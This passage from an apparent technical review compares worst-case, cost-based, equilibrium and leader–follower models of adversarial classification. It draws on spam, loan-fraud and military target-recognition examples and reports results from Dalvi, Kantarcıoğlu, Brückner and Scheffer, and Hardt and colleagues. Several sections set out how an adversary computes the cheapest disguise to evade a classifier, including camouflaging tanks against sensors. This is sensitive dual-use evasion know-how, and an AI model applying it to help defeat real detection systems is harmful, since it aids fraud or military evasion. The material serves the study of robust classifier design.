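Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation*, found a similar problem in text classification. They rewrote a scam email to get past a simple filter while keeping its meaning. A string of meaningless letters evaded the filter even better, so an unrestricted simulated enemy would prefer the nonsense, although no real scammer could use it. They then required the altered text to stay close to the original on a similarity scale that runs up to 1. The loosest limit they tested, 0.9, consistently gave the lowest median performance. Classifiers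 trained with the tightest limit, 0.999, performed far more consistently than those trained against an unrestricted enemy, though the average gain was modest.

This is evidence against making the permitted set too large, not against worst-case reasoning itself. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* moves further from the worst case by proposing that a classifier should withstand most permitted changes instead of all of them. That standard makes sense for rain or sensor noise, but it gives weaker protection against an enemy, who can search for a rare change that fools the classifier and use it every time.

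Defenders of the worst case also argue that the alternatives rest on assumptions that may fail. According to Brückner and Scheffer, playing a Nash equilibrium is safe only if the enemy is rational and plays its part of the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unique, and the enemy knows nothing about the classifier in advance. Their leader–follower model does not require secrecy, but it still needs an estimate of the enemy's costs. In the convoy example, a fielder who buys the radar classifier in the belief that the enemy hates delay will miss 50 percent of vehicles if that belief is wrong.

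### When the permitted set is too small

A worst-case analysis requires no assumption about what the enemy wants, but it does require one about what the enemy can do. Suppose the fielder assumes that no score can move by more than 0.5 and reports a guaranteed average error of 30.9 percent. If the enemy can move scores by 1, the error can reach 50 percent. The calculation is still correct, but only for an enemy weaker than the real one. Gao and colleagues note that a network's worst-case loss never falls as the attack radius grows, so a guarantee at one radius does not limit the loss at a larger one.

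A worst-case guarantee depends on the kind of change the enemy can make as well as its size. In Globerson and Roweis's model, the enemy can delete features but not add them, so their method offers no guarantee against a decoy with a false gun barrel. Training a network against 3 percent changes to each pixel gives no guarantee against a camouflage net that covers half the vehicle.

Capabilities may still be easier to estimate than motives. Benfield and colleagues suggest setting the limit by comparing original and altered versions of the same item, though they concede that spam filters rarely have both. An army with a captured net could record one of its own vehicles with and without the net and measure how much the score changes. It could not do this for a net that the enemy has yet to design, and if it widens the permitted set to allow for one, the guaranteed error may rise towards 50 percent.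 A permitted set also cannot represent an enemy's reluctance to use a tactic. The enemy in the convoy example can use nets, so the set must include them, even if the enemy would almost never accept the delay.

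## The case for counting the enemy's costs: adversarial classification

Other researchers give each disguise a cost and predict that the enemy will use it only when evasion is worth more than that cost. Their error rates are usually lower than the worst case, but whoever fields the classifier has to estimate what the enemy wants. Dalvi and colleagues published an early model of this kind in 2004 and tested it on spam, so any application to weapons is an analogy.

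### What each side gains and pays

In this model the fielder has a utility, a number measuring gain or loss, for each of four outcomes: a target flagged or missed, and a non-target flagged or passed. The fielder also pays for each feature it measures. That cost is negligible for email, so the spam experiments did not test this part of the model, but the cost would matter to a military deciding whether to buy a second sensor.

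The enemy gains a benefit B when the classifier misses a target that it would otherwise have flagged, and incurs a cost for each feature it changes. The enemy alters a target only if the sum of these costs is less than B. Dalvi and colleagues give the example of a spammer, who will not edit a message so heavily that it no longer helps to sell the product.

In the worked example with two bell curves, this rule determines the enemy's reach. If lowering a score costs c per unit, the largest change worth making is B/c. With the threshold at 1,

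miss rate = Φ(B/c − 1)

The miss rate is 50 percent when B equals c. If the cost c doubles, the reach falls to 0.5 and the miss rate falls to 30.9 percent, although the classifier has not changed.

### The cheapest successful disguise

The classifier in the 2004 model is naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of each other within each class. For each feature it computes

log odds = ln [ P(feature | target) / P(feature | non-target) ]

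The classifier adds these up, adjusts for how common targets are, and flags the object if the total exceeds a threshold set by the fielder's utilities. In one version of the spam experiment, the fielder gained 1 for each correct decision, lost 1 for each missed spam message and lost 10 for each false alarm. The filter should flag a message only if it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not.

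The gap is the amount by which an object's total exceeds the threshold. To hide a target, the enemy must lower the total by at least the gap, and it looks for the cheapest way to do so:

minimise the total cost of the changes, subject to total drop in log odds ≥ gap

Dalvi and colleagues call the solution the minimum cost camouflage.

Suppose a tank with a hot engine, tracks and a gun barrel has a gap of 3. Hiding the engine's heat lowers the total by 3 and costs the enemy 5. Hiding the tracks lowers it by 2 and costs 2, and so does hiding the barrel. Neither is enough alone, but together they lower the total by 4 and cost 4, which is less than the cost of hiding the engine's heat. If evasion is worth 6, the enemy hides the tracks and the barrel. If it is worth only 3, the enemy sends the tank undisguised and the classifier flags it. In Globerson and Roweis's worst-case model, the enemy would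 hide whichever feature counted most, whatever the cost.

With many features, this becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard to solve exactly. Dalvi and colleagues round the log odds to whole steps and build up the answer one feature at a time. In two of their three spam scenarios, this method took less than five milliseconds per message on average.

### The classifier's counter-move

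The fielder can work out the same disguises. It then recomputes how often a target will look like each object z that the sensor might record:

P′(z | target) = Σ P(x | target) + I(z) · P(z | target)

The sum covers every x that the enemy would disguise as z. I(z) is 1 if the enemy would leave a target that looks like z undisguised, either because the ordinary classifier already misses it or because a disguise would cost too much. Otherwise it is 0. This enemy can disguise only targets, so the probabilities for non-targets stay the same.

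In the tank example, suppose that 4 percent of undisguised targets and 9 percent of non-targets show a hot engine but no tracks or barrel. If the two classes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, an ordinary classifier labels such an object a non-target. But suppose another 53 percent of targets start with all three features, and the enemy hides the tracks and barrel on each. At least 57 percent of targets will then show only the hot engine. An object that looks like this is now over six times as likely to be a target as a non-target, so the adversary-aware classifier labels it a target.

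This can work well in the bell-curve example. With a threshold of 1 and a reach of 1, the enemy lowers every target score between 1 and 2 to just under 1. A fielder who expects this can flag the narrow band just under 1, where those targets now are, and stop flagging scores between 1 and 2, where only non-targets remain. The miss rate returns to 15.9 percent and the false-alarm rate falls to about 2.3 percent. The average error is about 9 percent, lower than with no enemy.

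This result depends on the enemy doing exactly what the fielder expects. If the enemy disguises nothing, targets that score between 1 and 2 pass as non-targets and the miss rate is 50 percent. The formula has the same weakness, because I(z) is 0 for any undisguised target that the enemy should have disguised.

### The spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A program played the spammer, for whom getting a message past the filter was worth 20. In one scenario, it could add words at a cost of 1 each. In another, it paid 0.1 for each character it added. In the third, it could replace words with synonyms at a cost of 1 each. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages:

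| Spammer's move | Missed by ordinary filter | Missed by adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Uses synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed 20 percent of untouched spam and 100 percent once the spammer could add words. The adversary-aware filter missed only 19 percent of the spam with added words. In that scenario it raised no false alarms, while the ordinary filter raised two. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the spammer rarely sends a message unaltered, so a legitimate message that looks like spam is easier to recognise. The adversary-aware filter was less effective against synonyms, missing 34 percent of the spam that used them.

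These figures also depended on how heavily the fielder penalized false alarms. When the penalty rose from 10 to 1,000, the ordinary filter went from missing 94 untouched messages to missing 165, and the adversary-aware filter went from missing 164 messages with synonyms to missing 229.

The cell marked "not reported" matters for a weapon. The ordinary filter caught 387 of the untouched spam messages, and the spammer found it worthwhile to disguise all of them by adding words. According to the formula, a filter built for that scenario would therefore classify all 387 as legitimate if they arrived untouched, and would miss at least 80 percent of the spam. A military that copied the method literally could build a classifier that recognised tanks under nets but missed tanks in the open. It could avoid this by assuming that some targets will be undisguised, but it would have to estimate how many.

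### One round of moves

The 93 missed messages result from one move by the spammer and one counter-move by the filter. They are not an equilibrium error rate, because the model assumes the enemy believes the classifier does not account for an adversary. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, describe the work as the first two steps of a process in which each side keeps making its best response to the other, and point out that the enemy does not respond optimally to the improved classifier.

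A third step could undo the gain. In the bell-curve example, an enemy that learned of the counter-move would leave its targets between 1 and 2 alone and lower those between 2 and 3 to just under 2. The classifier would then miss 84 percent of targets, compared with the 50 percent that the original threshold would have missed.

The model also assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and utilities, and that the enemy knows the classifier exactly. Dalvi and colleagues concede that neither side is likely to know all this, but think each could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call it unrealistic to assume that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly.

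Dalvi and colleagues had practical reasons for not solving for an equilibrium. They state that a Nash equilibrium always exists if every possible disguise either costs one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires the exact probability of every object. In general, there are also far too many possible strategies to search. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 objects, and the number of ways to divide them into targets and non-targets has more than 300 digits. They also consider it highly unrealistic to assume that a real opponent plays optimally, as an equilibrium requires.

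In the scenario with added words, the game continued for several rounds. In each round, the spammer trained its own naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and disguised its messages to beat that model. The fielder then responded. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's utility alternated between two values.

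The alternation came from the words that the spammer added. It chose the words most typical of legitimate mail, which then appeared in so much spam that the next model no longer treated them as signs of legitimate mail, so the spammer stopped using them. Once they had disappeared from spam, the following model again associated them with legitimate mail. The spammer then went back to them, so an error rate measured in one round would not have predicted the rate in the next.

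### Performance at equilibrium as the measure

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, proposed judging a classifier by its error rate after both sides have stopped adapting. Their paper is the most direct source for the idea that reliability is the outcome of a game. They argue that a classifier's early success is a poor guide to its long-term performance, and that users should predict that long-term performance before paying to deploy the system.

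To explain why the two sides might stop adapting, they give the example of a program that detects hijacked computers by counting the emails each one sends. The attacker can avoid detection by sending fewer emails, but a hijacked computer that sends almost none earns nothing. The side fielding the program can lower the alarm threshold, but eventually the program flags too many innocent machines. At some point neither side gains by adjusting further.

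In their model, the fielder first chooses the features to measure and the type of classifier, and these stay fixed. The enemy then chooses a disguise T, a rule that changes the whole distribution of targets. The fielder observes the result and retrains, which gives the best classifier against T, written h_T. The enemy anticipates this and picks the disguise with the highest gain:

W(T) = average profit per target, counting only targets that h_T misses

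T* = the disguise that maximises W(T)

The pair of T* and h_T* is the equilibrium, and the classifier's score is its error rate there:

equilibrium error = (share of non-targets × false-alarm rate) + (share of targets × miss rate)

This game is generally not zero-sum, so the equilibrium error is a "value of the game" only in a loose sense. Several disguises may also give the enemy the same maximum profit but result in different error rates for the fielder. In that case, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest reporting the average or maximum error rate.

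A formula for T* is rarely available, so a computer program searches for it by simulated annealing. The program picks a disguise, generates a sample of disguised targets, retrains the classifier and averages the profit from the targets that get through. It then tries a similar disguise and keeps it if the profit is higher. Sometimes it also accepts a lower profit, though less often as the search goes on, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a disguise that is better only than similar ones. For simple cases with one feature, the program instead checks a fine grid of possible disguises.

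### Three features compared

One of those simple cases shows how the ranking of classifiers can change. Non-targets and targets are equally common, and each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and, for non-targets, mean 1. The enemy earns 1 when an undisguised target gets through, and this profit falls in proportion to how far a disguise moves the feature. In the table below, the errors without disguise follow from the bell curves, and the errors at equilibrium come from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues.

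| Feature | Target mean | Profit lost per unit of change | Error without disguise | Error at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 16% |
| X2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 10.6% | 13% |
| X3 | 4 | 0 | 6.7% | 23% |

X3 would look best in a test on undisguised targets, where it has the lowest error, but it has the highest error at equilibrium because the enemy can change it at no cost. X1 has the highest cost to change, and its error stays almost the same, but it separates the classes less well initially. X2 has the lowest equilibrium error because it separates the classes fairly well and has a substantial cost to change.

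The 23 percent also depends on the model's assumption that the enemy can only multiply a target's feature by a constant. Multiplying X3 by a quarter lowers the target mean to 1, the same as for non-targets, but also cuts the standard deviation to a quarter of its original value. The targets then bunch around 1, and a classifier that flags that band has an average error of about 21 percent. An enemy who could shift the mean without shrinking the spread would make the two classes identical and raise the error to 50 percent, the same as guessing.

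In another simulation with one feature, the equilibrium error began to fall sharply only when each unit of change cost the enemy about a fifth of an object's full profit. Below that level, it was still worthwhile for the enemy to disguise its objects heavily. If weapons behaved similarly, making camouflage slightly more expensive might not reduce the miss rate.

Designers can use the same method to choose a combination of sensors. In a simulation with five features, where 30 percent of objects were targets, the pair of features with the lowest initial error started at 2.0 percent and ended at 23.4 percent. The pair with the next lowest rose from 2.3 percent to 29.7 percent, almost the 30 percent error of a classifier that never flags anything. Another pair started at 7.7 percent but ended at only about 12 percent.

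These last figures come from a shortcut that treats each feature separately, because a full search over many features takes too long. In one test with two features, the shortcut gave an error of 3.4 percent, while the exact equilibrium error was 5.6 percent. That gap may not matter for ranking features, but it would matter to a fielder that had promised an error rate below 5 percent.

### Three figures for one loan classifier

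Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also applied the method to 5,850 loan applications from an American online lender. Their classifier used details such as income, debts and credit score to separate borrowers who paid on time from bad risks. Applicants can lie about some of these details, and the lender never checked some claims, such as home ownership.

The classifier was about 90 percent accurate on the original data. In the worst case, where applicants could change any detail for free, its accuracy fell to about 61 percent. The researchers then assumed that improving any of five details, including the credit score, would cost an applicant $500 per step, when the average loan request was about $9,000. Accuracy at the estimated equilibrium was 72 percent. They concluded that the lender need not prepare for the worst case. Doing so might force it to raise interest rates and lose good borrowers.

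The three accuracies are for the same type of classifier. A statistician testing on past cases would report an error rate of about 10 percent, a worst-case analyst about 39 percent, and a supporter of equilibrium analysis about 28 percent. The gap between the last two is the benefit of knowing the enemy's costs.

But the researchers chose the $500 themselves. They found similar results at $300, $400 and $600, so the result does not depend on the exact amount within that range, though the range itself could still be wrong. They also built part of the "bad" class by taking applications that the lender had removed, cutting the stated income to a third and tripling the debt ratio. No real applicant responded to the classifier, so the 72 percent is a prediction that nobody has checked against behaviour.

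A loan fraudster's costs can at least be measured in dollars. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later survey funded by the US Army Research Office, Kantarcioglu and Xi defend measuring success by the payoff to whoever fields the classifier, because a heavily disguised attack may become harmless, as when a spam message loses its sales pitch. A disguised tank is harmless only if the disguise keeps it from fighting, and a tank under a net may still be able to fire.

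### Should the enemy move first?

In this model the enemy is the leader and the fielder is the follower. Brückner and Scheffer object that the enemy must then disclose how it will change the data before the fielder commits to a classifier, which contradicts the usual idea of an adversarial problem. The fielder's task becomes easy, since it only has to train on data the enemy has already altered. Brückner and Scheffer make the fielder the leader instead.

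The order of moves can change the miss rate considerably. In the zero-sum example with radar and heat classifiers, the miss rate was 20 percent when the enemy had to commit first and 40 percent when the fielder did. If the real enemy can see the fielder's choice before making its own, an equilibrium in which the enemy moves first may be far too optimistic.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues had defended their order of moves a year earlier, arguing that it matches how operators maintain a classifier. Operators install it, the enemy changes its behaviour, and they adjust the settings when they notice. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues argue that choosing the features and classifier type before the game gives the fielder an advantage, even though the enemy then leads. Kantarcioglu and Xi add that a fielder dissatisfied with the equilibrium can change the game by choosing other features or another type of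 classifier, or by making disguises more expensive.

For weapons, the better order of moves depends on which side can change faster. If the enemy needs a year to replace its camouflage nets and the fielder can retrain within a week, the enemy has in effect committed first, provided the fielder can tell which of its images show disguised targets. It will not have images of targets it never noticed. If the classifier is sealed inside a missile stored for ten years, the fielder has committed first, and the enemy can design its nets around a program that will not change.

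## The case for a leader–follower model: Stackelberg prediction games

The fielder of a sealed missile moves first, and so does the fielder of software that operators can update, because the software stays fixed between updates while the enemy can look for disguises that defeat it. Brückner and Scheffer built their Stackelberg prediction game around this order of moves. The fielder, as leader, commits to a classifier, and the enemy may know it completely before choosing a disguise.

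Adversarial training assumes the same order of moves, but its enemy cares only about causing errors. The follower in a Stackelberg prediction game has its own interests, including avoiding effort, much like the spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model. Brückner and Scheffer tested the game on email and did not discuss weapons, so the tank example below is an analogy.

### Two cost functions

The classifier is linear. It multiplies each feature of an object by a weight, adds the products to get a score, w·x, and flags the object if the score is positive. After seeing the weights, the enemy changes each object's features from x to x′. If all objects count equally, the two sides minimise these costs:

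fielder's cost = average of L(w·x′, y) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

enemy's cost = average of ℓ(w·x′) + average of (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖²

L is the fielder's loss from misjudging an object whose true class is y, and ℓ is the enemy's loss, which grows with the score. ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ scales this penalty, which discourages needlessly large weights. The last term is the evasion cost, scaled by ρ. It is quadratic, so doubling the change quadruples the cost.

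Neither cost is the negative of the other, so the game is not zero-sum. The fielder's problem has two levels:

choose w to minimise the fielder's cost, given that x′ minimises the enemy's cost for that w

If several disguises suit the enemy equally well, the fielder assumes the most harmful one. Two-level problems are hard to solve even when every formula is linear, so Brückner and Scheffer concentrate on cases where each object has a single best disguise. They let the enemy move features to any value and require the enemy's loss to be smooth and convex, meaning that its slope never falls as the score rises.

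### Why large weights invite large shifts

For a single object, the enemy minimises ℓ(w·x′) + (ρ/2)‖x′ − x‖². A small further change to the features alters the first term at the rate ℓ′w, where ℓ′ is the slope of the enemy's loss at the new score, and alters the second at the rate ρ(x′ − x). At the minimum the two rates cancel:

ℓ′w + ρ(x′ − x) = 0

x′ = x + τw, with τ = −ℓ′/ρ

The enemy therefore changes each feature in proportion to its weight. Any other change would cost effort without lowering the score as efficiently.

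The simplest enemy loss is linear, ℓ(z) = z. Its slope is always 1, so τ is −1/ρ, and the new score is

w·x′ = w·x − ‖w‖²/ρ

The score falls by the squared norm of the weights divided by ρ. An earlier example used a classifier that looked for a hot engine, tracks and a gun barrel, then subtracted 3. A tank with all three features scored 3 with weights of 4, 1 and 1, and also with weights of 2, 2 and 2. Suppose the enemy can partly hide each feature and ρ is 6. The squared weights add up to 18 in the first case and 12 in the second, so the disguise lowers the tank's score to 0 with the uneven weights and to 1 with the even ones. The first classifier misses the tank, but the second still flags it. Globerson and Roweis's worst-case method also favoured even weights, but here the preference follows from the penalty on evasion.

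Under the linear loss, rescaling the classifier can change whether it catches a disguised tank. If the fielder doubles the even weights to 4, 4 and 4 and subtracts 6 instead of 3, every decision about undisguised objects stays the same. The undisguised tank's score rises to 6, but the squared weights now add up to 48 and the disguise lowers the score by 8, so the classifier misses the tank. A real crew cares only about whether the classifier flags its tank, and would use the same disguise against both versions. The enemy in this model uses a heavier disguise against the second version because it weighs the effort of disguise against how low the score gets, even when a higher score would also avoid detection.

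Brückner and Scheffer combine all senders of email, honest and dishonest, into a single player, so the linear loss also lowers every score by the same amount, including those of non-targets. A fielder who was free to move the threshold could cancel this shift completely. With a hinge loss for the fielder, the game reduces to a known type of support vector machine with uneven margins. It penalizes targets that score below 1 + ‖w‖²/ρ before any disguise, and non-targets that score above ‖w‖²/ρ − 1.

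Their other main version uses a logistic loss, ℓ(z) = ln(1 + e^z). The loss is close to zero for low scores and close to a straight line for high ones, so the enemy works hardest on the objects with the highest scores. In the tank example, the disguise would lower the score by about 2.1 instead of 3 with the uneven weights, and by about 1.6 instead of 2 with the even ones, so both classifiers would still flag the tank.

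The logistic version also predicts little change to most non-targets. With ρ at 4, the simulated senders added or deleted about 32 words per spam message but only three per legitimate message. With ρ at 1,024, they changed fewer than two words per spam message and practically none in legitimate mail.

### The test on four email collections

Brückner and Scheffer compared filters on four collections of email, three of which each covered about three to seven years. They drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in each collection, trained every filter on this sample, and repeated the process 20 times. They then tested the filters on all the later messages, divided into 20 batches by date. They scored the filters by F-measure, which combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter flags.

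Four collections with 20 batches each give 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table compares the logistic Stackelberg filter with the other filters, counting a win only if the difference was significant at the 5 percent level.

| Rival filter | Stackelberg filter better | Rival better | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 | 6 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 57 | 5 | 18 |
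| Stackelberg game with a worst-case enemy | 48 | 9 | 23 |
| Support vector machine trained against worst-case rescaling of features | 30 | 18 | 32 |
| Stackelberg game with linear enemy loss | 23 | 10 | 47 |
| Nash model with simultaneous moves | 16 | 14 | 50 |

The first two rivals don't model the enemy, and both performed much worse than the Stackelberg model. The next two assume the worst case, and their losses support the charge that this approach is too pessimistic, at least for spam. But the Nash model, in which the enemy also has its own costs but neither side sees the other's choice, performed about the same as the Stackelberg model. The experiment is therefore good evidence for modelling the enemy's costs but almost none for making the fielder the leader.

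The fourth collection covered only about three months of 2007, and most of the filters performed similarly on it. Brückner and Scheffer believe that its old and new messages were too alike for a model of change to help. The advantage over the ordinary filters also shrank on the email provider's collection as they increased the number of training messages from 50 to 3,200.

The messages were archived, and their writers had never seen the filters in the test. The writers were responding to other filters, or to changes in what they had to sell. The test shows that the game-based filters held up better as spam changed, but not how any of them would perform against an enemy who had studied it, which is the situation the leader–follower model describes. The researchers also chose ρ by cross-validation, which means testing different values on a held-back part of the old mail to see which worked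 best. As with Globerson and Roweis's method, a military would lack such examples before a war.

Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024), in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, retested the 2011 game over longer periods. They used 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007 and about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews from 1998 to 2014. From each dataset, they trained on the 2,000 oldest items and tested on each later year separately. Their own game drops the assumption that the enemy has a single best disguise. The enemy chooses how often each of 1,000 words appears in the text it generates, and if several choices serve it equally well, the fielder expects the most harmful one.

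Their game beat the 2011 game on email in every year from 2003. On reviews, the 2011 game was better from 2004 to 2006, and theirs matched or beat it from 2007. They count a year as a success if at least one of seven settings did better, but anyone fielding a classifier has to choose the setting in advance. Compared with an ordinary classifier, their game was generally worse on email up to 2001 and no better on reviews in 2004 and 2005, but it did better in later years. Preparing for an enemy can therefore reduce accuracy until the enemy adapts.

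Benfield and colleagues (2025) found that the 2011 game beat an ordinary classifier on many of the email tests but struggled to do so on the reviews. They suspect that, given how they encoded the reviews, squared distance is a poor measure of how much a writer has changed a text. It may be a poor measure for radar images too, since a cheap net might alter thousands of pixels while an expensive engine shroud alters a few dozen.

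### The leader's best threshold

The worked example with two bell curves avoids the question of distance, because each object has only one score. As before, the enemy can lower the scores of its own targets by up to its reach, here written r. Once the fielder commits to a threshold t, every target that would have scored below t + r gets through:

miss rate = Φ(t + r − 2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

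With a reach of 1, a fielder who keeps the threshold at 1 misses 50 percent of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 15.9 percent, for an average error of 32.9 percent. The fielder can do better by allowing for the response in advance. The best threshold is again where the two curves cross, but the response has in effect moved the target curve down by r:

t + r − 2 = −t, so t = 1 − r/2

Substituting this threshold into the two formulas gives the same value for both error rates, which is therefore also the average:

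lowest average error = Φ(r/2 − 1), for r up to 2

For a reach of 1, the fielder commits to t = 0.5, and both error rates are 30.9 percent.

| Reach r | Best threshold | Both error rates at the best threshold | Miss rate if t stays at 1 | Average error if t stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 22.7% | 30.9% | 23.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30.9% | 50.0% | 32.9% |
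| 1.5 | 0.25 | 40.1% | 69.1% | 42.5% |
| 2 | any | 50.0% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

At a reach of 2, the enemy can erase the difference between the two means, and no threshold does better than guessing. A longer reach cannot raise the lowest average error further, because the fielder can always flag everything or nothing.

The formula resembles Φ(β − 1), the worst-case bound from the same two curves when the enemy could move any object's score by up to β in either direction. Moving only the targets by r narrows the gap between the curves as much as moving both groups by r/2. A fielder who wrongly assumed that the enemy could also raise the scores of non-targets by 1 would expect an average error of 50 percent instead of 30.9 percent.

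When the reach is 1, anticipating the enemy cuts the miss rate by 19 percentage points but raises the false-alarm rate by 15, so the average error falls by only two points. Whether this is an improvement in practice depends on how much each error matters, since the average counts them equally. Most of the rise in average error from 15.9 percent comes from the enemy's reach, and no choice of threshold removes it.

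Testing only on undisguised targets would lead to choosing the wrong threshold, because the average error on those targets is lower at a threshold of 1 (15.9 percent) than at 0.5 (18.8 percent).

The solution also depends on the fielder keeping its commitment. Retraining on images of disguised targets would push the threshold down again, and the enemy would follow. Below 0.5, each step down would add more false alarms than it removed misses, so a fielder who keeps retraining can end up worse off than one who chose 0.5 and kept it.

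### When everyone wants to pass

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies the same order of moves with applicants instead of enemies. In its example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. In the model, the classifier's designer, called Jury, publishes a rule. Each applicant, called Contestant, then decides whether to change their features at a known cost.

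An applicant receives +1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection. As in the worked example, the applicant changes only if the cost is below 2. If a unit of change costs c, the reach is 2/c.

The designer's payoff is the probability that the classifier, after the applicant's response, agrees with the true label of the original features. Hardt and colleagues use the term "strategic maximum" for the highest payoff any classifier can achieve. They define it for the whole population from which applicants come, whereas Brückner and Scheffer define their equilibrium for the objects in the training sample. A claim about reliability needs to cover the population, because a classifier might do well against disguised versions of 400 particular tanks and worse against the next 400.

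To get from a sample to the population, Hardt and colleagues rely on what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each state has a level g, and moving from x to x′ costs

c(x, x′) = max(0, g(x′) − g(x))

Moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books, and throwing books away is free. Moves that don't raise g cost nothing, so an applicant only has to consider the accepted state with the lowest g. The designer loses nothing by accepting every state at or above that level, so choosing a classifier reduces to choosing one threshold on g. The algorithm tries each relevant threshold s, counts everyone with g above s − 2 as accepted, and keeps the threshold with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. It needs only the original examples and the cost function, not examples of altered features.

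They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum if the number of labelled examples m satisfies

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8

For a margin of five percentage points and 95 percent confidence, this requires about 1.75 million examples, far more than the 59 trials of a zero-failure test. The bound has to hold for every possible population, and a particular one may need far fewer examples. The zero-failure test checks one finished classifier on the inputs it receives, while this theorem covers the choice of a classifier and its performance after a predicted response.

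Separable costs do not fit every disguise. Painting a sand-coloured tank green costs money, and so does painting it back, but separable costs require one of the two directions to be free. For more general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even coming close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) shows a different obstacle by constructing a set of classifiers that a program can ordinarily learn from examples, but not once people respond strategically, even with very simple costs. Suitable geometric structure removes this obstacle.

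The larger problem in applying this theory to weapons is that enemies differ from applicants. In the usual model, as *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2026) describes it, people seek a positive classification whatever their true label, so good and bad applicants all want the same result. On the battlefield, that would mean that lorries and buses also adjust their appearance to avoid the classifier.

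In the worked example, this would make the enemy's disguises harmless if every object could lower its score by up to 1. A fielder who set the threshold at 0 would then flag exactly the objects that would have scored 1 or more without disguise, and both error rates would return to 15.9 percent, the same as with no enemy. But bus drivers usually don't know or care about the classifier. If only the targets respond, a threshold of 0 gives a miss rate of 15.9 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. The average error is 32.9 percent, no better than leaving the threshold at 1.

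Applicants can also respond by acquiring the quality the classifier is meant to detect. In *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), a person's response can change the true label as well as the features, as when a pupil reads the books. Putting a net over a tank changes only its features. Hardt and colleagues consider zero-sum models a poor fit for their problem because a school and a good pupil both gain from the pupil's admission. The fielder and the owner of a real target share no such interest, although the fielder and the bus driver do.

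Their spam experiment is closer to the enemy's case. They tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam, and simulated spammers responding to the classifier. The algorithm outperformed a support vector machine even when there was little gaming and the algorithm's assumptions about the costs of gaming were wrong.

### Solving larger games

The worked example has a formula for its solution because each object has one score. For classifiers with thousands of features, much of the recent progress concerns a game in which both sides have squared losses. The enemy wants each object to receive a particular score z, and minimises

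(w·x′ − z)² + γ‖x′ − x‖²

where γ is the price of change, like ρ before. The best response again has the form x + τw, and it produces the score

(w·x + αz)/(1 + α), with α = ‖w‖²/γ

This is a weighted average of the honest score and the score the enemy wants, z. The score moves halfway to z if the squared weights add up to γ, and three-quarters of the way if they add up to 3γ. The fielder looks for weights that keep these averages as close as possible to the true values.

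*Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2021) turned this task into a standard type of convex problem, but the matrix calculations were slow for large datasets. *Solving Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss* (2022) found a change of variables that makes the task equivalent to finding the best point on a sphere. The method has to assume that a best classifier exists, because one point on the sphere corresponds to infinitely large weights. Gao and colleagues avoided the same problem by bounding a network's parameters.

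In April 2026, Wei, Xu and colleagues published a simpler procedure for searching the sphere in *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality*. The procedure keeps two copies of the answer. At each step it moves one copy to reduce the loss, ignoring the sphere, then moves the other to a nearby point on the sphere and adjusts a penalty that pulls the two together. It does the most computationally demanding matrix calculation only once.

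In a test with 30,000 features and 15,000 examples, where almost all the entries were zero, the new procedure took 0.7 seconds, a fast method for the sphere took 1.3 seconds, and the 2021 type of solver took 342 seconds. With 90,000 examples, however, the new procedure took 9.0 seconds and the sphere method took only 2.8 seconds.

Wei and colleagues show that their procedure settles at a stationary point, where no small step along the sphere reduces the loss at first order. They claim that this gives the best possible classifier, and seem to assume that every stationary point is optimal, which is not always true. On a circle, for example, the points nearest to and farthest from an outside object are both stationary points of the distance to it. In their experiments on wine ratings, building data and insurance charges, though, the results agreed almost exactly with those of the slower solver,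 which does guarantee the optimum.

The squared loss is a doubtful model of a tank crew, because it implies that an enemy who wants a score of 0 would spend effort raising a well-hidden target's score from −1 towards 0. The method also applies only to linear predictors, and modern image classifiers are far from linear. Wei and colleagues list the restrictions to squared loss and linear predictors among the matters for future work.

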